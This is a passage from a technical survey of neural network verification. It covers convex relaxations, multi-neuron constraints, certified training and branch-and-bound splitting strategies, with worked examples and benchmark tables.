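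To bound the whole network, the verifier writes a linear program whose unknowns are the inputs and every z and a. The affine steps become equations, each unstable ReLU becomes its triangle, and the solver maximizes y. If the maximum is at most c, the query is UNSAT. Because the triangles depend on l and u, the solver must first run twice for each hidden neuron to compute these bounds.

DeepPoly and CROWN solve a simplified version of the same program. They replace the triangle's two lower edges with one line, so they can use back-substitution instead of a solver. This enlarges the set of allowed values, which can't lower the maximum, so their upper bounds are never smaller than the full program's.

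### The single-neuron barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the limit also holds for methods that seem to avoid the triangle. One such method keeps the ReLU graph exact but drops the equations that connect the neurons. For each dropped equation, it adds to the objective a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails. That amount is zero on every real run of the network, so any multipliers give a valid bound. Each neuron then contributes a linear expression in its own z and a, which the verifier maximises over the exact graph. But a linear expression has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and here the hull is the triangle. The best multipliers therefore give exactly the value of the linear program, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier.

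To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the full linear program, with the tightest possible range for every hidden neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained partly on adversarial images to classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. When each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by up to 0.1, the network misclassified 15.86% of test images under a gradient attack. An exact solver with a one-hour limit proved that no attack could raise this error rate above 34.37%. The linear program could only prove a limit of 61.59%, and a fast CROWN-type bound 71.34%. Solving the linear program therefore improved on the fast bound by about 10 points, but at least 27 points of the remaining gap came from the relaxation itself.

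How loose the triangle relaxation is depends heavily on the network. The result was very different for a network of the same shape trained to minimise such a bound directly. Its true figure was 14.45%, while the linear program gave a bound of 17.24% and the fast method gave 18.32%.

### Two neurons in one constraint

In the running example, the upper edges of the two triangles are a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, which add up to a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. In fact the constant can be 1 instead of 2:

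a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Checking the four corners is enough to prove this for the whole input square. The left side is convex in the inputs and the right side is linear, so the left side minus the right side is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner.

| Corner (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | a1 + a2 | (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
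| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two sides are equal at every corner, so the constant can't be any smaller. Since (z1 + z2)/2 equals x1, the constraint gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. This proves, without splitting any neuron into phases, that y never exceeds 2.5.

The constraint would be false at z1 = z2 = 2, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. It holds only because that point lies outside the diamond of pairs (z1, z2) that can occur. A verifier that stores only the separate ranges [−2, 2] for z1 and z2 can't derive the constraint.

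### kPoly and PRIMA

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, turned this idea into a general method, k-ReLU, which the literature also calls kPoly. It relaxes groups of k neurons from the same layer jointly. For each group, the method

1. finds limits on the group's inputs that include relations between them,
2. splits that input set by the phases of the k neurons, so that the outputs are linear on every piece,
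3. computes the convex hull of all the pieces together, in the 2k dimensions of the z and a values.

In the running example, the corner points of the pieces are the four corners of the input square and its centre. In the coordinates (z1, z2, a1, a2), the hull of these five points has five faces. Four of them are a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ z2, and the fifth is the joint constraint. These five inequalities imply the upper edges of the two triangles, so in this example the joint relaxation is tighter than the separate triangles and uses five inequalities instead of six.

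The time needed to compute an exact hull grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which limits the number and size of the groups kPoly can process. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exact hull with an approximate one that can be computed in polynomial time in the worst case and still encloses every true point. Its groups typically contain three to five neurons. For the first step, it uses limits on every sum in which each z has the coefficient −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 limits per group of k neurons, or 26 for three neurons and 242 for five. For two neurons there are eight, which describe the diamond in the running example exactly.

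A layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to use. PRIMA therefore divides the layer into sets and picks groups within each set so that any two share at most a fixed number of neurons. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA can process up to 100 times as many groups as kPoly. In their experiments, PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks and up to 34% more on networks with the smooth tanh activation function. It also handled an autonomous-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons in a few minutes.

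The choice of groups remains a weak point. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* notes that kPoly and PRIMA set their grouping parameters by trial and error, and that the same settings may work poorly on another network or even another layer. Some groups are also redundant because other groups' constraints already imply theirs, so computing their hulls wastes time.

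### One neuron with all of its inputs

The barrier applies to methods that relax a as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) overcomes it, still relaxing one neuron at a time, by treating a as a function of all the values that feed into z. The paper gives an exact formula for the convex hull when those values lie in a box.

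For a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) in the running example, the formula gives two upper bounds, a1 ≤ x1 + 1 and a1 ≤ x2 + 1. The triangle's upper edge is the average of these two, so it is looser than the smaller one wherever x1 and x2 differ. For a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the bounds are a2 ≤ x1 + 1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding a1 ≤ x2 + 1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, the same result as the joint constraint. This works well because the first layer's inputs fill a box. In later layers, the incoming values depend on each other, and a box around them doesn't capture that dependence.

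A neuron with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10^30 of these upper bounds. The verifier doesn't need to list them, because a procedure whose running time grows linearly with the number of inputs can take a point that the current relaxation allows and find the bound it violates most, or confirm that it violates none. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly, computes the point at which its bound is reached, swaps in the most violated upper bounds and propagates again. OptC2V adds the violated bounds to the triangle linear program over three rounds.

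They tested the methods on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, leaving out those the network mislabels. The table shows two MNIST networks, whose names give the number of layers and the neurons per layer. The times are average seconds per image.

| Method | 6×100: verified | 6×100: time | 9×200: verified | 9×200: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 5.6 |
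| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 57.2 |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 2,824.7 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 3,450.7 |
| kPoly | 441 | – | 506 | – |
| No counterexample found | 842 | – | 911 | – |

The kPoly figures come from Singh and colleagues, who reported average times between 40 seconds and 8 minutes on different hardware. The last row counts the images on which a gradient attack failed, so it is an upper limit on how many any sound verifier could prove robust.

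On the 9×200 network, the triangle program took about 500 times as long as DeepPoly and verified 48 more images. FastC2V took about 10 times as long as DeepPoly and verified 133 more. It beat the triangle program on every one of the seven networks except a convolutional network trained for provable robustness. Still, more than a third of the images in the last row of the table remained undecided for every method.

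### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. The joint constraint in the running example is a cut. Adding cuts to a linear program is easy, but the verifier then has to run a solver, which is slow. GCP-CROWN (Zhang et al., 2022) extends bound propagation to handle cuts directly.

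The method moves each cut into the objective. The right side of a cut minus its left side is never negative on a real run, so the verifier may add that difference to y, times any multiplier β ≥ 0, and still have an upper bound on y. In the running example this gives

y ≤ (a1 + a2) + β·((z1 + z2)/2 + 1 − a1 − a2).

For β between 0 and 1, back-substitution with the triangle's upper edges turns the right side into x1 + 2 − β, which is at most 3 − β. Raising β from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the bound from its old value of 3 to 2. The verifier can find good multipliers by gradient steps on a graphics processor, as α-CROWN does for its slopes.

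GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a solver for mixed-integer programs, which produces them as a by-product. The program represents the phase of each ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the cuts can relate z values, a values and phases from several layers. Zhang and colleagues reported that GCP-CROWN solved every query in one standard benchmark, oval20, and twice as many queries in another, oval21, as the best tool of the 2021 competition. On a large network, however, the solver may find few useful cuts in time. A later method instead derives cuts from failed branches of the search.

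### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce computation by building joint constraints for only a few neurons. Their method, PMNR, first computes DeepPoly bounds for the whole network. It then scores each unstable neuron by how wide the output bounds would remain after fixing that neuron's phase, and selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the largest total score. Branch-and-bound verifiers use similar scores to decide which neuron to split.

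For the chosen neurons, PMNR takes the gap between each a and its upper or lower line, and adds up the gaps with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Requiring at least two nonzero coefficients leaves 4 combinations of coefficients for two neurons and 20 for three. The next step is to find the smallest constant that bounds each sum. PMNR computes a bound for each combination of phases and keeps the loosest, which is valid whichever phases occur.

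In the running example, with coefficients of 1, PMNR must bound (a1 − z1/2) + (a2 − z2/2). This expression equals x1 when both neurons are active, x2 when only the first is active, −x2 when only the second is active, and −x1 when neither is active. None of these values can exceed 1, so the constant is 1 and PMNR gives the joint constraint.

Finally, linear programs use the new constraints to tighten the ranges of the other neurons. The procedure repeats up to ten times. Shmuel and Katz built it into Marabou, where it runs only once, before the search. The search still uses DeepPoly, because running PMNR at every step would take too long.

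They tested it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, allowing 14,100 seconds per query. They also ran PMNR-ALL, a version that builds constraints for nearly all groups of neighbouring unstable neurons in all layers.

| Bounds before the search | Queries solved (of 344) | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| PMNR | 301 | 619 s |
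| PMNR-ALL | 94 | 4,622 s |

Each version's average time covers only the queries it solved, so the averages are for different sets of queries. On one network with 14 narrow layers, PMNR solved 29 queries and DeepPoly solved 26, but PMNR averaged 1,321 seconds and DeepPoly 16. Plain Marabou was faster on the easier queries for most networks. PMNR gained the most on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where it solved 98 of 100 queries and DeepPoly solved 33.

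PMNR-ALL solved no queries on three of the six networks. On a fourth, which contains products and a softmax, it solved all 36 in an average of 6,485 seconds, while PMNR solved 29 and DeepPoly solved 10. The extra constraints therefore helped when the verifier could finish computing them. PMNR-ALL is Shmuel and Katz's own stand-in for methods that relax every neuron jointly. They did not test against PRIMA, kPoly or verifiers that run on graphics processors, so it is unclear from these results how PMNR would rank among the fastest tools.

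### Why a loose bound can win

When a bound fails to decide a query, a verifier can split the query into two subproblems, one for each phase of a neuron, and bound them separately. The total time is the number of subproblems times the time per bound, so a tighter bound speeds up the search only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time for each.

On the 9×200 network, a verifier could instead run DeepPoly about 500 times in the time the triangle program needs for one image. That is enough to bound all 256 phase combinations of eight neurons. Fixing a neuron's phase removes its relaxation error, whereas the triangle program only reduces it. Graphics processors increase DeepPoly's speed advantage because they can bound many subproblems at once, while general linear-programming solvers benefit much less from them.

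The same arithmetic explains why search-based verifiers rarely update the ranges of hidden neurons. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), they usually compute those ranges once at the start and then improve only the bound on the output. For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the ranges can take 10 seconds per subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* instead keeps the linear functions from the first pass, shrinks the input box to fit the current subproblem, and evaluates the same functions on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds.

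A more precise version adjusts one multiplier at a time on a graphics processor. Each round takes 0.0028 seconds. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations, and its average error was only slightly smaller (0.0007 against 0.00085). With these faster updates, the number of subproblems fell by up to 96% on some benchmarks. So tighter bounds shorten the search considerably if the verifier can compute them with very little extra work.

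Tighter relaxations also take more memory. The triangle relaxation needs only l and u for each neuron, so a layer of 1,000 unstable neurons needs 2,000 numbers. Adding four joint constraints for each of the layer's 499,500 pairs of neurons would make about two million inequalities. A verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once must also store separate multipliers for each subproblem. Tighter relaxations are therefore easiest to justify before the search, where the verifier computes them once and every subproblem benefits.

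### Training with tighter bounds

Certified training tunes a network's weights so that a verifier can prove it robust. For each training example, it bounds the network's outputs over the box around the example and lowers the loss for the worst outputs those bounds allow. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust.

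Training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks, even though these bounds overstate the worst case less. Salman and colleagues pointed to 2018 work by Gowal and colleagues in which plain intervals, the loosest bounds of all, gave the best certified accuracy of the time after careful tuning. In 2021, Jovanović and colleagues compared relaxations systematically and found that several tighter ones led to lower certified accuracy than intervals, a pattern they called the paradox of certified training.

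Their explanation is that training follows the slope of the loss, so the loss must change smoothly with the weights, and tighter relaxations can make it jump or change very sharply when the weights change slightly. The running example with w = a1 − a2 has such a jump. DeepPoly sets the lower slope of the second neuron by comparing u with −l, which are both 2 here. Lowering that neuron's bias by 0.001 gives slope 0 and a bound of 2 on w, while raising it by 0.001 gives slope 1 and a bound of 2.999. The interval bound is 2 in both cases.

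A second explanation is that training adapts the network to the bound. Intervals lose precision when positive and negative contributions cancel. In the running example, they make the range of z1 + z2 twice as wide as the exact range, so the ratio of exact to computed width is 0.5. Mao and colleagues found in 2023 that interval training raises this ratio, which makes the loose method accurate on the networks it produces. It does so by restricting the weights, which reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Training with other bounds can also reduce this accuracy. A small network that Salman and colleagues trained with a linear-programming bound, for perturbations of 0.3 per pixel, mislabelled 39.22% of the unperturbed test images.

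Later work supports both explanations. SABR, a 2022 method by Mark Müller and colleagues, computes interval bounds only for a small box inside the full region, placed where an attack finds a high loss. These bounds are not sound for the full region, but they restrict the weights less, and a precise verifier checks the network after training. SABR improved both ordinary and certified accuracy. In 2024, Balauca and colleagues tested the smoothness explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. With this smoothing, training with tight relaxations beat the best earlier methods in many settings on networks of the same design. Tight bounds therefore seem to do worse in training largely because the loss is hard to optimise.

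### What any relaxation can prove

The success of interval training raises the question of whether networks with tight interval bounds can compute everything a task needs. Baader, Mirman and Vechev gave a partly positive answer in 2020. They proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds, on every box in the region, are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. However, the network may be enormous, and training may never find it.

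Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2022 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval analysis can't prove. In 2024, Baader and colleagues found that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis for more functions of one input. But for some simple convex functions of several inputs, no ReLU network that computes them has exact bounds, even under the triangle relaxation.

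*On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (2024) asks whether joint constraints provably remove this limit. They don't if the verifier relaxes one layer at a time, even if it groups all the neurons of a layer together, as a small example shows. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(−x). The next layer computes w = a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2), which is the smaller of a1 and a2. One of the two is always 0, so w is always 0. The possible pairs (a1, a2) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Their convex hull is a triangle that includes (0.5, 0.5), where w would be 0.5. Even the tightest convex relaxation of the first layer therefore allows w = 0.5, and no relaxation of the second layer can rule it out.

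Constraints that span both layers would solve this example, but a convex hull over the whole network is as hard to compute as the exact answer. Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves it too. On each half, one of the two neurons is always zero and the other is linear, so even the triangle program returns exactly 0.

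## Refinement by splitting: branch-and-bound

In the last example, splitting the input range at x = 0 made even the triangle program exact. Branch-and-bound, a technique from combinatorial optimisation, repeats such splits until the bounds decide the property on every piece. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that earlier verifiers for ReLU networks are special cases of one branch-and-bound family.

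### The procedure

The verifier keeps a list of subproblems. In the definition that *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses, a subproblem is a part of the input box together with a set of neurons in fixed phases. At the start, the list contains only the whole box with no fixed phases. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list. If the list is empty, return UNSAT.
2. Compute an upper bound on y for this subproblem.
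3. If the bound is at most c, the subproblem contains no counterexample. Close it and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, run the real network on one or more inputs from the box. If an output exceeds c, return SAT with that input.
5. Split the subproblem into two that together cover it, add both to the list and go back to step 1.

An UNSAT answer is sound because the closed subproblems together cover the whole box. Step 4 can use a heuristic search with no guarantee. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains that this is enough because any real input gives a value that the true optimum must match or beat.

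Step 2 can use any sound bound. Early verifiers solved the triangle linear program for every subproblem, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes as the typical choice. The fastest tools now use back-substitution on graphics processors.

### The tree for the running query

For the query "can y exceed 2.5?", the search needs five subproblems, or nodes. Each bound comes from back-substitution.

| Node | Fixed phases | Linear bound on y | Largest value | Result |
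|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x1 + 2 | 3 | split neuron 1 |
| 2 | neuron 1 inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| 3 | neuron 1 active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split neuron 2 |
| 4 | both active | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |
| 5 | neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |

The three closed leaves cover all four phase combinations because node 2 closes without a decision about neuron 2. Branch-and-bound saves work over listing every combination by closing nodes early in this way.

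Node 3 shows that a split can fail to improve the bound. Fixing neuron 1 as active removes that neuron's relaxation error, but the new linear bound reaches its maximum at (1, 1), where z2 = 0 and the upper line for neuron 2 is 1 above the true ReLU value.

If the threshold were 1.5, step 4 could end the search at the root. The root bound is largest where x1 = 1, and running the network on any such input gives y = 2.

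### Why splitting on neurons is complete

A neuron split creates one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0, and the neuron is linear in both. If the network has n unstable neurons, every path in the tree reaches a fully linear network after at most n splits, so the tree has at most 2^n leaves. Once the network is linear, finding the largest y is a linear program over the box and the sign conditions on the split neurons. Its solution either closes the subproblem or gives a real counterexample, so the search always ends.

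The argument fails if the verifier fixes the phases but ignores the sign conditions. Take the output w = a1 − a2 from the section on abstract interpretation, with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active. Then w = −z2 = x2 − x1, which reaches 2 on the input square at (−1, 1). But neuron 2 is active only when z2 ≥ 0, so w cannot exceed 0 in this subproblem, and the point (−1, 1), where z2 = −2, lies outside it. Plain back-substitution would still give an upper bound of 2, and with both phases fixed, no neurons are left to split.

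### Split constraints in bound propagation

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to include the sign conditions in back-substitution without a linear-programming solver. Let s = 1 for a neuron fixed as active and s = −1 for one fixed as inactive. Then s·z is never negative inside the subproblem, so for any multipliers β ≥ 0

y ≤ y + Σ β_j·s_j·z_j,

where the sum runs over the split neurons. The verifier back-substitutes the right side. When it reaches the layer of a split neuron, it adds β_j·s_j to that neuron's coefficient and continues down to the inputs. The result is a linear function A·x + b whose coefficients depend on the multipliers β and the lower slopes α, and the bound for the subproblem is

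min over α in [0, 1] and β ≥ 0 of (max over x in the box of A(α, β)·x + b(α, β)).

The original paper states this for lower bounds, so its signs are reversed. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize β and α together by gradient steps. GCP-CROWN later extended this idea from split constraints to cuts.

To see the effect, take w = a1 − a2 with neuron 2 active and neuron 1 still unstable:

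w + β·z2 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 − z2 + β·z2 = (β − 0.5)·x1 + (1.5 − β)·x2 + 1.

The largest value over the square is |β − 0.5| + |1.5 − β| + 1. With β = 0 this is 3, reached at (−1, 1), which again lies outside the subproblem. Any β between 0.5 and 1.5 gives 2, the true maximum. The multipliers would not help at node 3 in the tree for y, because the point (1, 1) satisfies z1 ≥ 0.

If a subproblem's sign conditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them all. In that case, once all the phases are fixed, the bound drops without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier closes the subproblem as it would any other.

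### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also cut the box in half along one input. This can narrow the ranges of all neurons at once, and each half is still a box, so the split needs no multipliers. In the running query, cutting at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 4/3 on the left half, which closes it, and 8/3 on the right half. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 gives two boxes, each with a bound of exactly 2.5, so both close. This tree also has five nodes.

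With a threshold of 2, the neuron tree still closes with five nodes, since all its leaves have a bound of 2, but input splitting never finishes. Some box always contains the corner (1, 1). If that box extends s below 1 in x1 and t below 1 in x2, neuron 2 is unstable in it and the bound at the corner is 2 + s·t/(s + t), which is above 2 however small the box is. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a similar example with a network that computes the larger of two inputs.

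When there is some margin between the true maximum and the threshold, the verifier can prove the property on small enough boxes, and whether the method is practical depends on the number of inputs. Splitting every input once creates 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 2^784 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs for small controllers and neurons for image classifiers.

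### Choosing the neuron to split

A poor split near the root slows the search because the wasted work is repeated in every subproblem below it. Strong branching, a common remedy in integer programming, tries several splits and keeps the one that improves the bound most. This takes too long for large networks, so BaBSR, the heuristic of Bunel and colleagues, estimates the improvement from splitting each neuron using its bounds and the biases of earlier layers. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR scores to shortlist neurons, then computes the bounds that result from splitting each one.

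Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this to two levels of simulated splits. Because the simulations take time, they run them only for the first five levels or rounds of the search and then return to the ordinary heuristic. In Marabou, they consider ten candidates and count how many unstable neurons each simulated split settles. If one branch settles *a* neurons and the other *b*, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1), which favours balanced trees. A split that settles nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores 0.8, while one that settles five on each side scores 2.3. In α,β-CROWN, they consider 15 candidates and score the improvement in the bounds.

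The simulations can also fix a neuron's state permanently. If neuron 7 has a positive input in both branches of a split on neuron 3, it is active for every input in the subproblem, whichever neuron the verifier eventually splits. Davis and colleagues use this inference in Marabou but call it unsound in α,β-CROWN, whose bounds can loosen after a split. The inference holds for any sound bounds, though loosening means the new ranges may be wider than the old ones.

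In Marabou, with a limit of 30 minutes per query, lookahead with a depth setting of 5 raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark built from neuron activation patterns. With a depth of 4 or 6, the count fell to 36. On networks for handwritten digits the changes were small, and in a few cases lookahead solved slightly fewer queries. Lookahead's overhead slowed one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, but a hard query took 66 seconds instead of 538.

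In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved only two more queries than FSB across six sets of image networks. Its average speedup was between 15% and 24% on the UNSAT queries that needed branch-and-bound.

### Branching guided by spurious counterexamples

BaBSR estimates an average effect over the whole subproblem. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that the failed bound contains more specific information. It treats branch-and-bound as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a loop in which each spurious counterexample shows where to refine. The next section describes the same loop applied to smaller networks.

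The DRG-BaB method finds the spurious counterexample without extra optimisation. The linear bound on y is largest at the corner of the box where each input takes its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit otherwise. The verifier runs the real network at this corner. If the output does not exceed c, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier measures how far each unstable neuron's upper line lies above the true ReLU value there. It multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound and splits the neuron with the highest product.

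On the running query, this reproduces the tree above. The root bound x1 + 2 leads to the corner (1, −1), where z1 = 0 and z2 = 2. There, the upper line is 1 too high for neuron 1 and exact for neuron 2, so the verifier splits neuron 1. At node 3 the corner is (1, 1), where the upper line for neuron 2 is 1 too high, so the verifier splits neuron 2.

A neuron with a wide range can have a small gap between its upper line and its true output. Li and colleagues compare two neurons. The first has range [−2, 18] and input 8, where its upper line is 1 too high. The second has range [−4, 4] and input 0, where its upper line is 2 too high. A heuristic based on width would select the first neuron, although splitting the second removes twice as much error.

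DRG-BaB's score for choosing splits leaves out gaps below the ReLU graph, because α-CROWN can reduce those by changing the slope. For given l and u, only splitting can tighten the upper line. On one network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, dropping the lower gaps from the score cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on the queries that both versions solved.

Li and colleagues tested the method inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives mean branches per query, with the mean time in seconds in brackets.

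| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5) | 996 (9.6) | 651 (8.4) |

The queries varied widely in difficulty, which the means don't reflect. The median number of branches was at most 52 for every heuristic on every network. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of queries, but its mean was 58% higher because of a few very hard ones. FSB had the smallest trees throughout and the lowest mean time on every network except Deep, so simulating splits still seems worth the overhead on most of them.

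### Which subproblem comes first

The order in which the verifier explores subproblems matters mostly when a query is SAT, because a good order can reach a counterexample early and skip the rest of the tree. When a query is UNSAT, the verifier has to close every leaf anyway. The verifier Oliva steers the search towards subproblems that look likely to contain a counterexample. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) tests Oliva, α,β-CROWN and two versions of the paper's own tool, BMiner, on 500 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

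| Verifier | Proved UNSAT | Found SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, exponential search | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, gradient search | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found far more counterexamples but proved about 80 fewer queries safe.

BMiner addresses a different inefficiency in ordinary branch-and-bound, which usually computes several failed bounds along a path from the root before one succeeds. If bounds never worsened from parent to child, a verifier could search for the depth of the first success as in a sorted list. Bounds in α,β-CROWN can worsen because it chooses its slopes afresh for each subproblem. In the trees that Ren and colleagues recorded, the bound never worsened along 97% to 99% of paths for four of the five networks, and along 72% for the other.

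The exponential version fixes the phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on further neurons at once until the bound succeeds. It then uses binary search to find the smallest depth at which the bound succeeds, and adds the untried sibling of each split along the path to the list. The gradient version also uses how far the bound misses each time. If the bound misses by 6 at the root and by 3 after four splits, this version predicts success after eight splits and tests there.

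Compared with α,β-CROWN, the gradient version reduced the average time by 17.0% to 29.2% depending on the network, and the exponential version by about 4%. An overshoot can make the gradient version slower, by 16.7% in the worst case. Skipping inner nodes can at most halve the number of bound computations for a given tree, so further gains require smaller trees. This is because a binary tree with m leaves has m − 1 inner nodes, and the verifier must still bound every leaf.

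### Tightening the box between splits

One way to shrink the tree is to use what each bound has already proved. At the root of the running query, y ≤ x1 + 2 shows that y is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Only inputs with x1 ≥ 0.5 remain. On this smaller box z1 and z2 both range from −0.5 to 2, the upper lines become 0.8·(z + 0.5), and

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This closes the query without a single split.

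This is the box-shrinking step from the last section, which Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping. For each linear constraint on the inputs, it computes the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the constraint, using a closed formula for each input. Neuron splits also provide such constraints. If a neuron is active, its linear upper bound in terms of the inputs cannot be negative, so the verifier can cut away inputs where that bound is negative.

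Complete clipping, which adjusts one multiplier at a time, uses the constraint itself to tighten the range of each selected neuron, as β-CROWN does for the output. With one constraint, the verifier can find the best multiplier without gradient steps, because the bound is a piecewise linear function of β that bends only where the coefficient of some input reaches zero, such as at β = 0.5 and β = 1.5 in the example with w. The verifier sorts these points and picks the best.

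The table shows results for three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits inputs. The first concerns the stability of neural controllers, and the last concerns networks used inside computer systems. Times are totals over the queries each method verified. Relaxed clipping here runs after each split, so every child gets its own clipped box.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
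|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million subproblems, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the smallest tree but was fastest only on the first benchmark. On nn4sys it removed only a few more subproblems than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long. The extra precision helped on harder controllers. For one drone model, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and 1.47 billion subproblems.

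### Cutting along a neuron's own boundary

In the running example, neuron 2 changes phase along the diagonal x1 = x2, which no sequence of axis-parallel cuts can reproduce. Hjort and Rezine's tool DCut cuts the input space along such lines, or along hyperplanes when there are more than two inputs. It rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, uses a linear-programming solver to find the smallest box around each piece in the new coordinates, and runs ordinary bound propagation on that box.

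In deeper layers the phase boundary is bent, and the verifier has only a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on z. DCut therefore makes up to three pieces: one where the lower bound is at least 0, so the neuron is active; one where the upper bound is at most 0, so it is inactive; and one in between, where it may still be unstable. Because of the third piece, Hjort and Rezine cannot guarantee termination.

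On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits one input at a time, on 93.53% of the queries. In one case DCut closed 64 subproblems and ReluVal closed 33,000. DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the queries, because it calls the solver for every cut. The paper does not compare DCut with α,β-CROWN, whose multipliers use the same phase boundaries without a solver.

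### Recurrent networks and smooth activations

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden values back into itself, so a verifier has to analyse a copy of each neuron for every step. Errors from early steps pass through all later ones. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split one neuron at one step and recompute the bounds for the steps after it. They rank the unstable neurons by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each hidden value contributes to the network's output. They keep the top five and split neurons at earlier steps first.

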